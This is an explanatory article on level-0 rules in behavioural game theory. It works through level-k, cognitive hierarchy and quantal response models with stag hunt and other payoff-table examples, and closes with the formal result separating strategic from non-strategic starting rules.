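# Level-0 rules in behavioural game theory: own payoff, opponent's payoff, welfare and fairness as starting points for reasoning about others

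## What is a level-0 player, and why does the starting point matter?

Behavioural game theory uses experimental data to predict how people choose when the result also depends on other people's choices, whereas classical game theory assumes perfect rationality. Many behavioural models treat strategic thinking as a series of steps in which a person starts with a simple idea of what others will do, works out a reply, perhaps works out a reply to that reply, and soon stops. The level-0 player is at the bottom of this series and chooses by a simple rule, without forming a belief about the other player and responding to it. Predictions about more sophisticated players depend on what a model assumes about the level-0 player, and researchers disagree about what to assume.

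### Games, best responses and equilibrium

The setting is the normal-form game, in which players choose at the same time and a table gives each player's payoff for every combination of actions. In the stag hunt, a standard example, two hunters each decide, without consulting each other, whether to hunt a stag or a hare. Catching a stag takes both of them, while either can catch a hare alone. In each cell below, the first number is the payoff for the player who picks the row and the second is for the player who picks the column.

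| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 10, 10 | 0, 7 |
| Hare | 7, 0 | 7, 7 |

A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what that player expects the other to do. In the stag hunt, a hunter does best by matching the other's expected choice, since Stag earns 10 rather than 7 if the other chooses Stag, and Hare earns 7 rather than 0 if the other chooses Hare. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which every player is best responding to the others, so nobody gains by changing only their own choice. The stag hunt has three equilibria. Both hunters choose Stag in the first, both choose Hare in the second, and both randomise in the third. Both hunters prefer the first to the second, but a hunter who doubts that the other will choose Stag has good reason to choose Hare.

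Equilibrium requires players to have correct beliefs about each other. In their survey *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2012) point out that experience can supply such beliefs, since people who play similar games many times tend to converge on an equilibrium. People playing a game for the first time lack this experience. Researchers call choices made without feedback or repetition initial play, and equilibrium is a poor guide to them. In *Predicting human behavior in unrepeated, simultaneous-move games*, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2017) pooled data from ten published experiments and found that behavioural models predicted people's choices better than Nash equilibrium did.

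### Reasoning in steps

The guessing game shows where equilibrium predictions fail. Each member of a group names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the group's average wins a prize. The average cannot exceed 100, so no guess above 67 makes sense. If nobody guesses above 67, no guess above about 44 makes sense either, and repeating this reasoning rules out every number except 0. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to name 0.

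In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) ran the game with groups of 15 to 18 people and a prize of 20 German marks a round. In the first round of the two-thirds version, nobody chose 0 and the average guess was about 37. Nagel proposed that people start from 50 and multiply by two-thirds a small number of times. A player who takes no steps names 50, one who expects an average of 50 names 33, and one who expects others to name 33 names 22. (The exact best reply is slightly lower, because one's own guess counts towards the average.) Almost half of the guesses were close to the first or second step, and at most a tenth were at the third step or beyond. When Nagel changed the multiplier to one-half, which moves the steps to 25 and 12.5, the average guess fell to 27. People who ignored the rules or picked numbers blindly would not have shifted in this way.

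Nagel's account is an early version of the level-k model, which Stahl and Wilson (1994) had also proposed, in a noisier form, in *Experimental evidence on players' models of other players*. People differ in their level, and a level-k player best responds to level k−1, so a level-1 player best responds to level 0. The rule that a model assigns to level-0 players is its starting rule. The usual choice is the uniform start, in which level-0 players choose every action with equal probability. In the guessing game, this gives an average of 50. Nagel noted that 50 might equally be a number that stands out, so we cannot tell from the guessing game whether level-0 players choose at random or are drawn to the midpoint.

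A level-2 player in this model believes that everyone else is at level 1, which is a strange thing to believe about a mixed crowd. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, changed that assumption. In a cognitive hierarchy each level responds to the mixture of all lower levels. Players know how common the lower levels are relative to one another, and they overlook anyone who thinks as far as they do or further. If f(h) is the share of level-h players in the population, a level-k player believes that the share of level h among the others is

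f(h) / [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k−1)].

Camerer and colleagues used the Poisson distribution, f(k) = e^(−τ) · τ^k / k!, for the share of players at each level k. Its only parameter, τ (tau), is the average number of steps. They argue that each further step demands more working memory, because a player must redo all the earlier calculations and add one. The ratio of the share at level k to the share at level k − 1 should therefore shrink as k rises. If it shrinks in proportion to 1/k, the shares follow a Poisson distribution.

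They found that a τ of about 1.5 suited many games, although Wright and Leyton-Brown later fitted the same model to their ten datasets and estimated τ at between 0.51 and 0.59. With τ at 1.5, 22% of players are at level 0, 33% at level 1, 25% at level 2 and the rest at higher levels. A level-2 player then believes that 40% of the other players are at level 0 and 60% at level 1. In the guessing game, this player expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and names about 27, whereas a level-2 player in the level-k model names 22.

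### Adding noise

Both models, in their plainest form, make everyone above level 0 a perfect calculator. Real people make mistakes, and they make cheap mistakes more often than expensive ones. Quantal best response builds this in. Write U(a) for the payoff that a player expects from action a. The player then chooses a with probability

P(a) = exp[λ · U(a)] / Σ exp[λ · U(b)],

where the sum runs over all the available actions b. The precision parameter λ (lambda) measures how sharply the player responds to differences in payoff. At λ = 0 the payoffs make no difference and every action is equally likely. As λ grows, the choice approaches an exact best response. The value of λ depends on the units of payment, since doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling λ.

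Suppose a hunter expects 5 from Stag and 7 from Hare. With λ at 0.5, the formula gives Hare a probability of 73%. If the hunter expected 12 from Hare instead, the probability would be 97%.

The quantal cognitive hierarchy (QCH) is a cognitive hierarchy whose higher levels use quantal best response. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2019), in *Level-0 Models for Predicting Human Behavior in Games*, set it out as a recursion:

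1. Level 0 follows the starting rule. Under a uniform start with m actions, each has probability 1/m.
2. Level 1 makes a quantal best response to level 0.
3. Level 2 makes a quantal best response to the mixture of levels 0 and 1, in their Poisson proportions, and so on upwards.
4. The prediction for the whole population is the average of all the levels, each weighted by its Poisson share.

With a uniform start, the model has only two parameters to estimate, τ and λ. In the 2017 comparison, it still predicted new data better than any of the established models that Wright and Leyton-Brown tested, including Stahl and Wilson's, which has five parameters.

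In the stag hunt, a level-0 player chooses Stag half the time. A level-1 player therefore values Stag at 5 and Hare at 7 and, with λ at 0.5, chooses Stag 27% of the time. With τ at 1.5, a level-2 player expects the other player to choose Stag with probability 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.27 = 0.36. Stag is then worth 3.6 and Hare is still worth 7, so the level-2 player chooses Stag 16% of the time. Across all levels, the model predicts that about 26% of players choose Stag.

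### What changes when the starting rule changes

In this calculation, the starting rule both describes how level-0 players choose and determines what every higher level responds to. The stag hunt shows how much each role matters.

In the cognitive hierarchy without noise, a hunter should choose Stag only if the other hunter is more than 70% likely to do so, because Stag is then worth more than the sure 7 from Hare. A uniform level-0 player chooses Stag 50% of the time, so level 1 expects 5 from Stag and picks Hare, as do all higher levels.

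If level-0 players look for their own highest possible payoff (the best-case rule), they choose Stag, which can earn them 10. The welfare rule, which looks for the largest total payoff, also selects Stag, since two stag hunters earn 20 between them and two hare hunters earn 14. A level-1 player who expects Stag can earn 10 from Stag or 7 from Hare, and so picks Stag. Under a worst-case rule, level-0 players choose Hare to avoid the risk of earning 0. A level-1 player who expects Hare would earn 0 from Stag and 7 from Hare, and so also chooses Hare.

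The table gives the resulting predictions for a whole population, with τ = 1.5 throughout and λ = 0.5 for QCH.

| Starting rule | Level 0 picks | Level 1 compares (Stag, Hare) | Level 1's best response | Stag, cognitive hierarchy | Stag, QCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Stag or Hare, 50% each | 5, 7 | Hare | 11% | 26% |
| Best-case or welfare | Stag | 10, 7 | Stag | 100% | 80% |
| Worst-case | Hare | 0, 7 | Hare | 0% | 2% |

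Changing the level-0 rule from a uniform to a best-case start raises the predicted share of stag hunters by 89 percentage points in the noiseless model. Level-0 players account for 11 of those points. The other 78 come from players at level 1 and above, who reason the same way as before but start from a different assumption about level-0 play.

For this reason the starting rule matters even to researchers who doubt that level-0 players exist. Crawford and colleagues hold that such players are normally rare or absent, and that level 0 exists mainly as a level-1 player's picture of the opponent. Even if nobody in the stag hunt is at level 0, changing the starting rule still changes the noiseless prediction from all Hare to all Stag. Wright and Leyton-Brown think that many people do play at level 0, in which case a wrong starting rule distorts the predictions for both those players and the higher-level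 players who reason about them.

Experiments on games of this type give the uniform start some support. Camerer and colleagues cite a range of studies in which players tend towards the "risk-dominant" action, which in a two-player stag hunt is the best response to an opponent who tosses a coin. In the table above, that action is Hare. A worst-case start also leads to Hare, so this game cannot distinguish the two starts. Lowering the payoff for Hare to 4 would distinguish them, because level 1 would then choose Stag after a uniform start (5 against 4) and Hare after a worst-case start.

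Group size provides a better test of the starting point. When a stag takes three hunters, a level-1 player with a uniform start sees a one-in-four chance that both others will turn up, so the expected payoff from Stag falls from 5 in the two-player game to 2.5. The uniform start therefore predicts that cooperation is harder to reach in larger groups, as experiments have found. A pure worst-case start predicts Hare at every group size, so it can't explain the difference.

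### Why the uniform start became the default

The uniform start is attractive mainly because it requires no insight into the game. A modeller can count the actions in any payoff table and give each the same probability. The uniform start also has a philosophical basis in Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which says that a person with no grounds for preferring one possibility to another should treat them as equally likely.

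Camerer and colleagues called uniform level-0 play a "placeholder assumption" and had a technical use for it. Researchers usually fit such models by looking for the parameter values that make the observed choices most probable. They multiply together the predicted probabilities of all the choices, so a single choice with a predicted probability of zero makes the whole product zero. In a noiseless hierarchy with a best-case start, one person who hunts a hare is enough to cause this. Uniform level-0 players prevent it because they choose every action with some probability. This argument is weaker for QCH, where quantal best response already gives every action a positive probability at level 1 and above.

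The assumption is convenient, but that does not make it believable. Wright and Leyton-Brown give the case of a dominated action (one that pays less than some other action whatever the other player does) that also yields very low payoffs for everybody. For example, the two hunters could have a third option, to set fire to the forest. Whoever does so gets 0, and the other hunter gets at most 1. No belief about the other hunter could justify this choice, and a player could rule it out by glancing at the payoffs. Yet under a uniform start, a third of level-0 players burn the forest. With τ at 1.5, that is about 7% of all players, and everyone at level 1 plans for a one-in-three chance that the other hunter will burn the forest.

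Predictions from the uniform start also depend on how the modeller lists the actions. Suppose the table splits Stag into three entries, for hunting with a spear, a bow or a net, and the payoffs are the same whichever weapons the hunters choose. The game is the same in substance, but level-0 players now choose some form of Stag three times in four. Stag then has an expected payoff of 7.5 for a level-1 player, and the prediction for level 1 switches from Hare to Stag.

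Both difficulties arise because the uniform start ignores the payoffs. A person can consider payoffs without predicting anyone's move. For example, the hunter might look only for the 10, or only avoid the 0. In QCH, such a rule replaces the probability 1/m at level 0, and the rest of the recursion is unchanged.

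## What simple rules might a player start from?

Level-0 players who consider payoffs may look only at their own or also at the other player's. In *ElementaryNet*, d'Eon, Murad and colleagues (2026) describe four numbers that could summarise an outcome for such a player: own payoff, the other player's payoff, their sum and their difference. Adding or subtracting the two payoffs gives no other numbers except these with their signs reversed, which add no information.

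The best-case and welfare rules lead to the same action in the stag hunt, so we need a larger game to tell all the rules apart. In the game below, Row chooses one of five actions and Column chooses L or R. Row's payoff comes first.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 1 | 0, 2 |
| B | 5, 3 | 4, 1 |
| C | 1, 11 | 2, 0 |
| D | 8, 6 | 3, 5 |
| E | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |

In the formulas below, a is an action of the player who is choosing and b is an action of the other player. The chooser's payoff is u(a, b) and the other player's is v(a, b).

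### Rules that use one's own payoffs

The best-case rule (maxmax) selects the action with the largest value of

max over b of u(a, b).

Row chooses A, which could pay 10 but pays nothing if Column plays R. The rule suits someone who wants a chance at the top payoff and does not consider how likely it is.

The worst-case rule (maxmin) selects the action with the largest value of

min over b of u(a, b).

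Row chooses B, which pays at least 4. Wright and Leyton-Brown point out that randomising is often safer than any single action, but it does not help here because Row can never earn more than 4 when Column plays R.

The worst-case rule is attractive because it guarantees a minimum payoff, especially when the opponent might be hostile. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, point out that players also need to know only their own payoffs to use it, whereas finding an equilibrium requires knowing the other player's too. They add that the rule is easier to calculate, but accept that this does not show that people use it. They also suggest that people who see the world as zero-sum, with one person's gain always another's loss, might use the rule in every game because it is the rational choice in two-player zero-sum games.

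A worst-case player ignores what caution costs. If Column plays L, B earns 5 where A would have earned 10. Savage (1951), in *The Theory of Statistical Decision*, proposed a criterion that counts such losses, for decisions in which a person has no probabilities to work with. In a game, the regret of an outcome is how much more the player could have earned by choosing differently while the other player's action stayed the same:

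r(a, b) = [max over a′ of u(a′, b)] − u(a, b).

The minimax-regret rule selects the action with the smallest value of

max over b of r(a, b).

Row's best payoff is 10 if Column plays L and 4 if Column plays R. Action D gives 8 and 3, so its regrets are 2 and 1. The largest regret is 2 for D, 4 for A, 5 for B, 9 for C and 7 for E. Row therefore chooses D, which is never the best reply but always gives a payoff within 2 of the best. This rule is harder to use than the previous two, since Row has to find the best reply to each of Column's actions before comparing any of the five.

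The symmetric rule also compares the player's own payoffs, but only in outcomes where both players do the same thing. It applies to symmetric games, in which the players have the same actions and swapping their actions swaps their payoffs. The rule selects the action with the largest value of

u(a, a).

The symmetric rule makes no recommendation in the five-action game, because Column does not have Row's actions. In the stag hunt it selects Stag, because 10 each beats 7 each. Wright and Leyton-Brown arrived at this rule by introspection about games such as the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two people each name an amount from 2 to 100. Both receive the lower amount, and whoever named more also pays a penalty to whoever named less. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to name 2, because each gains by slightly undercutting the other. The symmetric rule selects 100, because that gives both players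 the most if they name the same amount.

Wright and Leyton-Brown (2014) report in *Level-0 Meta-Models for Predicting Human Behavior in Games* that the vast majority of people name 97 or more. That fits the symmetric rule much better than it fits equilibrium. But people name much lower amounts when the penalty is large. The symmetric rule cannot explain this, because nobody pays a penalty when both players name the same number.

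### Rules that use the other player's payoffs

The opponent-payoff rule selects the action with the largest value of

max over b of v(a, b).

Row chooses C because it contains Column's payoff of 11. The motive could be pure generosity, since C gives Row at most 2. A player who saw the 11, concluded that Column would play L, and chose A as the best response would no longer be at level 0.

The welfare rule selects the action with the largest value of

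max over b of [u(a, b) + v(a, b)].

Row chooses D, where the payoffs of 8 and 6 add up to 14. The motive is to get the highest total for the two players, however it is divided.

The fairness rule selects the action with the smallest value of

min over b of |u(a, b) − v(a, b)|.

Row chooses E, which can give both players 3, leaving no gap between their payoffs. With more than two players, the gap is the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs in the outcome. Wright and Leyton-Brown base this fairness rule on experiments in which people care about equal treatment, such as the ultimatum game, where one person proposes how to split a sum of money and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing.

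The fairness rule considers only how equal the players' payoffs are, not how large. In the stag hunt with a third option of setting fire to the forest, two hunters who both burn it get 0 each, which is as equal as 10 each. The rule is therefore indifferent between all three actions, and a third of level-0 players burn the forest, the same share as when they choose uniformly at random.

All three rules judge an action by its best possible outcome, but Column may not make the choice that leads to it. C gives Column 11 if Column plays L but 0 if Column plays R. E leads to equal payoffs after L but a gap of 3 after R, whereas D has a gap of 2 either way. If Row judged each action by its worst outcome for Column, for the total or for equality, Row would choose D every time. In *Cognition and Behavior in Normal-Form Games*, Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Broseta (2000) offer a reason for focusing on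 the best outcome, which is that a player who maximises the total implicitly assumes that the other player is doing the same.

Welfare and fairness also require payoffs that are comparable between people. Doubling all of Row's payoffs doesn't change the best-case, worst-case or regret choices, but it moves the fairness choice from E to D, where the outcome (3, 5) becomes (6, 5). This matters little in experiments that pay both players at the same rate, but it could matter when a point is worth more to one player than to the other.

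Players can care about the difference between payoffs out of rivalry as well as fairness. Hargreaves Heap and Seven discuss players who want to maximise u − v, their own payoff minus the other player's. In this game, an optimistic rival in Row's position chooses A, as a best-case player would, because it offers the biggest possible lead, 9. A cautious rival chooses B, as a worst-case player would, because it offers the biggest guaranteed lead, 2.

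The table gives the number that each rule assigns to Row's actions. For regret and fairness, the smallest number wins.

| Rule | Payoffs used | A | B | C | D | E | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-case | Own | 10 | 5 | 2 | 8 | 3 | A |
| Worst-case | Own | 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 | B |
| Minimax regret | Own | 4 | 5 | 9 | 2 | 7 | D |
| Opponent-payoff | Other's | 2 | 3 | 11 | 6 | 4 | C |
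| Welfare | Sum | 11 | 8 | 12 | 14 | 6 | D |
| Fairness | Difference | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | E |

### What the higher levels make of each rule

In the level-k model, Row's starting rule reaches Row's own level 2 by way of Column's level 1.

| Row's level 0 | Column's payoffs from L and R | Column's level 1 | Row's level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (best-case) | 1, 2 | R | B |
| B (worst-case) | 3, 1 | L | A |
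| C (opponent-payoff) | 11, 0 | L | A |
| D (welfare or regret) | 6, 5 | L | A |
| E (fairness) | 3, 4 | R | B |
| Uniform | 4.8, 2.4 | L | A |

Four of the starting rules thus lead to the same level-2 choice as the uniform start. The best-case and fairness rules have very different motives, but both change that choice because they lead Row to an action against which Column does slightly better with R.

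Row's level 1 responds to Column's level 0. Every rule in the table of scores selects L when Column applies it, because L contains Column's highest payoff, Row's highest payoff, the largest total and the only equal outcome, and is also Column's safer action and the one with less regret. Row's level 1 therefore chooses A whichever of the six rules Column uses. If Column's level 0 is uniform instead, Row's level 1 expects 5 from A, 4.5 from B and 5.5 from D, and chooses D.

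### What one choice can reveal

If an experimenter sees Row choose D, Row may have been a level-0 player maximising the total payoff or minimising regret, or a level-1 player responding to an opponent who chooses uniformly at random. Row may also have been playing the game's only Nash equilibrium, in which Row plays A and D half the time each and Column plays L 60% of the time.

Small changes to the payoffs can distinguish between some of these explanations. If Column's payoff from D and L falls from 6 to 1, the welfare rule switches to C, while minimax regret and the response to a uniform opponent still select D. If instead Row's payoff from A and L rises from 10 to 11.5, the response to a uniform opponent switches to A, which is now worth 5.75 on average against 5.5 for D. Minimax regret still selects D, because D's largest regret rises to 3.5, still below A's 4.

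Researchers often have to accept such overlaps. Costa-Gomes and colleagues designed 18 games to separate different types of player. But in all 18, a level-0 optimist, who picks the action that could give them the highest payoff, chooses the same action as a level-1 player, who best responds to an opponent who chooses at random, with every action equally likely. Researchers therefore cannot tell the two types apart from their choices in these games.

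In the five-action game, A and B are also ambiguous, since players at level 1 or 2 may choose them. C and E are more informative. Both are dominated by B, which pays Row more whatever Column does, so no belief about Column could make them a best response for someone who cares only about their own payoff. B also has a higher best case, a higher worst case and a smaller maximum regret, so a player who exactly follows a best-case, worst-case or minimax-regret rule would not choose C or E either. The remaining explanations are concern for the other player's payoff, error and random choice.

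The symmetric rule is an exception among the rules that compare own payoffs because it can select a dominated action. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, so cooperation is dominated, yet both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The symmetric rule compares only those two outcomes and therefore selects cooperation.

### All-or-nothing and graded rules

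Each rule so far picks a winning action and ignores the rest. When actions tie for best, *A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2018) has the player choose among them with equal probability. Under such all-or-nothing rules, a tiny difference can decide the choice. In their 2014 talk, Wright and Leyton-Brown use a game with three actions for each player, in which Row's own payoffs are 100, 10 and 30 from X; 40, 50 and 90 from Y; and 41, 42 and 40 from Z. They describe regret as useless for choosing between these actions because the largest regret is 60 for all three. In fact it is 59 for Z (100 − 41), so an all-or-nothing rule that minimises the largest regret selects Z with certainty because of a one-point difference.

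A graded rule scores each action by how well it meets the criterion, because two actions with very high payoffs may both be attractive even if one payoff is slightly higher. One way to turn the scores into probabilities is to divide each by their total. In the five-action game, the graded best-case scores are 10, 5, 2, 8 and 3, which add up to 28. Row then chooses A 36% of the time and D 29% of the time, instead of always choosing A.

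Rules that favour the smallest number, x, must convert it so that smaller numbers get higher scores. Wright and Leyton-Brown use either 1/x or −x, depending on how the model converts scores into probabilities. Here 1/x is undefined for E, whose gap is zero. Using −x works with an exponential formula like the one for quantal best response. If each action's probability is proportional to exp(−gap), Row chooses E 65% of the time and each of the other actions about 9% of the time.

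Grading a rule can change what the higher levels do. Under the all-or-nothing best-case rule, Row's level 0 always plays A, so Column's level 1 plays R. Under the graded version, Column expects 3.71 from L and 2.75 from R, so it plays L, and Row's level 2 switches from B to A. The same switches happen under the graded fairness rule, where Column expects about 3.8 from L and 3.3 from R. In both cases, Row's level 0 now sometimes plays C, against which L gives Column 11 and R gives it 0. The two rules whose level-2 predictions differed from the uniform start's now give the same prediction as it does.

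Graded rules also share a weakness of the uniform start, because listing an action more than once makes it more likely to be chosen. Suppose the stag hunt again lists Stag three times, once for each weapon. The probability of Stag under the graded rule then rises from 10/17, or 59%, to 30/37, or 81%. An all-or-nothing best-case player always chooses some form of Stag, however many times it is listed.

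A modeller can combine several rules, or several versions of one rule, by giving each a weight and estimating the weights from data.

### One name for several rules

The word "altruistic" causes the most confusion because papers use it for two different rules. Costa-Gomes and colleagues define their Altruistic type as a player who seeks the largest sum of payoffs, which is the welfare rule, and Bayer and Renou (2016), in *Logical abilities and behavior in strategic-form games*, use the label in the same way. D'Eon and colleagues use "purely altruistic" for reasoning that considers only the opponent's payoffs. In the five-action game, an altruist in the first sense chooses D and an altruist in the second sense chooses C. The difference affects how experiments are interpreted, because a player who maximises the total may also be looking after themselves. For example, D could give Row a payoff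 of 8, more than any other action except A.

Other labels are easier to translate. The Optimistic and Pessimistic types of Costa-Gomes and colleagues follow the best-case and worst-case rules. Their Naïve type best responds to an opponent who chooses uniformly at random. They list it as nonstrategic, but it is a level-1 player in the models described here. "Minimax" without the word "regret" usually means minimizing the opponent's highest possible payoff. That rule is the reverse of the opponent-payoff rule and selects A, where Column can get at most 2.

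The welfare rule is also called "efficiency", as in Wright and Leyton-Brown's 2014 talk, but Bayer and Renou use Efficiency for a player who cares about both payoffs and plays the equilibrium of the resulting game. Their Inequity Aversion type also plays an equilibrium, unlike the fairness rule. It first reduces Row's payoff by half of any amount by which Row is behind and a quarter of any amount by which Row is ahead. After this adjustment, B is worth 4.5 after L and 3.25 after R, while E is worth 3 and −0.5. B still dominates E, so this type would never choose E, the action that the fairness rule selects.

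## Can a rule that looks at the other player's payoffs still be non-strategic?

The opponent-payoff, welfare and fairness rules use the other player's payoffs, which a player would also need to predict the other's choice. It is therefore less obvious that someone who follows one of these rules is at level 0. The wording of a rule does not show whether a player who follows it is responding to a belief about what the other will do.

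The formula for the best-case rule includes no belief about the other player, and in the stag hunt it selects Stag because that action can pay 10. Yet in every game the rule's choice is also a best response to one particular belief, that the other player will do whatever makes the chooser's highest payoff possible. In the stag hunt, no action can do better than Stag against that move, because 10 is the hunter's highest payoff anywhere in the table. A hunter who looks only for the 10 would therefore make the same choice as one who trusts the other hunter to help.

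A strategic rule can also be rewritten to look non-strategic. Take the instruction "find the column with the other player's highest payoff, then choose the action that gives you the highest payoff in that column". Its wording does not involve beliefs, but it produces exactly the choice of a level-1 player who expects the opponent to aim for their own highest payoff.

### Two signs of strategic behaviour

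In *A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior*, Wright and Leyton-Brown consider which payoffs can change a rule's choice, rather than how the rule is worded. Predicting another player's move requires knowing that player's payoffs, and responding well requires knowing one's own. A strategic model's choices should therefore depend on both players' payoffs.

A model is "other-responsive" if changing only the other player's payoffs can change its predictions. The two games below, adapted from d'Eon and colleagues, illustrate this. Row's payoffs, listed first, are the same in both.

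| | Game 1: L | Game 1: R | Game 2: L | Game 2: R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 10, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 0 | 0, 10 |
| Down | 0, 10 | 10, 0 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 |

In Game 1, Column earns 10 from L and nothing from R, whatever Row does. A Row player who works this out chooses Up. In Game 2, R is the better action for Column, so the same player chooses Down.

Other-responsiveness is not enough to make a model strategic. The welfare rule also switches from Up to Down, because the outcome with a total of 20 moves, but it does so without predicting Column's choice. Wright and Leyton-Brown therefore add a condition about the chooser's own payoffs. A model is "domination-averse" if it almost never predicts a badly dominated action. More exactly, for any small probability there must be a margin such that, if one action beats another by more than that margin whatever the other player does, the model gives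 the worse action less than that probability.

Quantal best response always meets this condition. If one action beats another by at least ζ (zeta) against every opposing move, its expected payoff is also at least ζ higher, whatever the player believes. The worse action's probability is then at most exp(−λζ) times the better action's. With λ at 0.5, a margin of 9.2 points keeps the worse action's probability below 1%, and 13.8 points keeps it below 0.1%.

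Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that a best response, exact or quantal, to any domination-averse opponent has both properties. The proof uses a pair of games like the one above. If one of Column's actions is better by a large enough margin, a domination-averse Column will probably choose it, and changing which action is better changes Row's best choice. Nash equilibrium therefore has both properties, and so do levels 2 and above in the level-k, cognitive hierarchy and QCH models.

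Each of the simple starting rules lacks at least one of these properties. A rule that uses only the chooser's own payoffs cannot be other-responsive. The opponent-payoff, welfare and fairness rules are other-responsive, but they allow any loss to the chooser if the outcome gives the other player enough, has a large enough total payoff, or is equal enough.

### One score per outcome

A list of rules that fail the test is less useful than a general account of why they fail. Wright and Leyton-Brown's account is the elementary model, which works in two stages. The model first replaces the payoffs in each outcome with a single outcome score,

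s(a, b) = φ(u(a, b), v(a, b)),

where φ (phi) is the same function for every outcome. It then turns the table of scores into a probability for each action, and uses nothing else about the payoffs.

Suppose the score is the sum of the two players' payoffs. The stag hunt's four outcomes then score 20, 7, 7 and 14. In both outcomes that score 7, one hunter gets 7 and the other gets 0, so the score alone does not show whether the chooser or the other hunter got nothing.

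The second stage can be arbitrarily complicated. Minimax regret is still elementary even though it uses the best reply to each of the other player's actions, because it computes those replies from the chooser's own payoffs. Graded rules are elementary too, because grading changes only how the scores become probabilities.

The first stage needs a restriction because a single score can encode both players' payoffs. If all payoffs are whole numbers from 0 to 99, a modeller could use the score 100u + v, which turns payoffs of 7 and 0 into 700 and payoffs of 0 and 7 into 7. The second stage could then recover both payoffs from every score, predict the other player's choice and best respond to it. Similar tricks work for payoffs with decimals, and information economists call them dimension smuggling.

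Wright and Leyton-Brown allow two kinds of score. A "dictatorial" score depends on only one player's payoff. A "non-encoding" score may combine both payoffs, but only if neither can be worked out from the score, even roughly. For any score and either player, there must be outcomes with that score in which the player's payoffs are arbitrarily far apart. The sum of the payoffs meets this condition, since a total of 7 could come from payoffs of 7 and 0 or of 1,000 and −993. Wright and Leyton-Brown called the condition "no smuggling" in the 2020 conference version of the paper and "non-encoding" in the 2022 version.

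Requiring that several outcomes share each score would not be enough. Wright and Leyton-Brown give the example of a score that rounds the first payoff down to a whole number, multiplies it by ten, and adds a fraction between 0 and 1 that rises with the second payoff. Infinitely many outcomes have the same score, because rounding discards part of the first payoff. But the first payoff can still be recovered from the score to within 1, and the second exactly.

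D'Eon and colleagues show that all four of their basic scores qualify.

| Score | Formula | Kind | Two outcomes with the same score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | u | Dictatorial | (10, 0) and (10, 1000) |
| Other's payoff | v | Dictatorial | (0, 10) and (1000, 10) |
| Sum | u + v | Non-encoding | (0, 1000) and (1000, 0) |
| Difference | u − v | Non-encoding | (0, 0) and (1000, 1000) |

The same is true of any weighted sum of the two payoffs. Someone who cares a hundred times as much about their own payoff as about the other player's would score outcomes by u + 0.01v. They would be indifferent between getting 1,000 while the other player gets nothing and getting nothing while the other player gets 100,000.

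### Why no elementary model has both properties

A model whose score depends only on the chooser's own payoff cannot be other-responsive, because changing the other player's payoffs does not change any score. With any other permitted score, two outcomes can have the same score even though one gives the chooser a far higher payoff. The proof builds a pair of games from two such outcomes. If the score is the sum of the payoffs, the outcomes could be (1000, 0) and (0, 1000). Column also chooses L or R in these games, but the choice does not affect the payoffs.

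| | Game 3: L or R | Game 4: L or R |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1000, 0 | 0, 1000 |
| Down | 0, 1000 | 1000, 0 |

Up dominates Down by 1,000 points in Game 3, and Down dominates Up by 1,000 points in Game 4. But the two players' payoffs total 1,000 in every outcome of both games, so the two tables of scores are identical and the model must give Up the same probability, p, in both. The dominated action therefore has probability 1 − p in Game 3 and p in Game 4, at least one of which is 50% or more.

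The argument also holds with a million in place of 1,000, so no margin is large enough to make the model avoid the dominated action. A model that uses only the difference score cannot distinguish an action that yields (1000, 1000) from one that yields (0, 0), because the difference between the players' payoffs is zero in both cases.

An elementary model that reacts to the other player's payoffs must therefore play badly dominated actions in some games. The welfare rule often picks the same action as a self-interested player would, and it picks a dominated action only when the other player's gain makes up for the chooser's loss. Wright and Leyton-Brown also prove, as a converse, that any domination-averse model that ignores the other player's payoffs is elementary.

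The proof assumes that payoffs have no upper or lower limit, but an experiment's budget limits them. If payoffs run from 0 to 100, a total of 200 means that both players get 100. The sum can hide a loss of at most 100, which happens when the total is 100. That is still a large loss in such an experiment, so the result is weaker when payoffs are limited but still relevant.

### Mixing several rules

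A modeller might seem to get around this result by combining rules. One rule could use the chooser's own payoffs to avoid dominated actions and another could use the other player's payoffs, so the mixture would have all the information needed for strategic reasoning.

Suppose 80% of the weight goes to the worst-case rule and 20% to the welfare rule. In Games 3 and 4, the worst-case rule always picks the action with the payoff of 1,000. The totals are all equal, so the welfare rule picks each action half the time, and the mixture therefore plays the dominated action 10% of the time. Raising the stakes does not reduce this rate. By contrast, quantal best response with λ at 0.5 would play the dominated action less than 1% of the time at a margin of 10 points and less than 0.01% of the time at 20.

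The general proof is similar. If every rule in the mixture uses only the chooser's own payoffs, so does the mixture, and it cannot be other-responsive. Otherwise, some rule with weight w uses another score. D'Eon and colleagues show that, for any size of loss, there is then a game in which the mixture plays an action dominated by that amount with probability at least w/2. Each rule chooses before the model averages the results, so the information one rule uses never reaches another.

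Wright and Leyton-Brown extend the result to mixtures like those in their earlier level-0 models, which leave out any rule that gives every action in a game the same probability and share its weight among the other rules. These mixtures cannot have both properties either.

Applying rules in a fixed order, by contrast, can make a player avoid dominated actions and respond to Column's payoffs without predicting what Column will do. Suppose a player first looks for dominated actions and, if there are any, picks at random among the rest. If there are none, the player uses the welfare rule. This player never chooses a dominated action. Neither Up nor Down is dominated in Games 1 and 2, so the player follows the welfare rule there and switches from Up to Down when Column's payoffs change. Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that no finite sequence of elementary models can match quantal best response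 to a domination-averse opponent in every game, so such procedures still cannot fully reproduce the standard strategic models.

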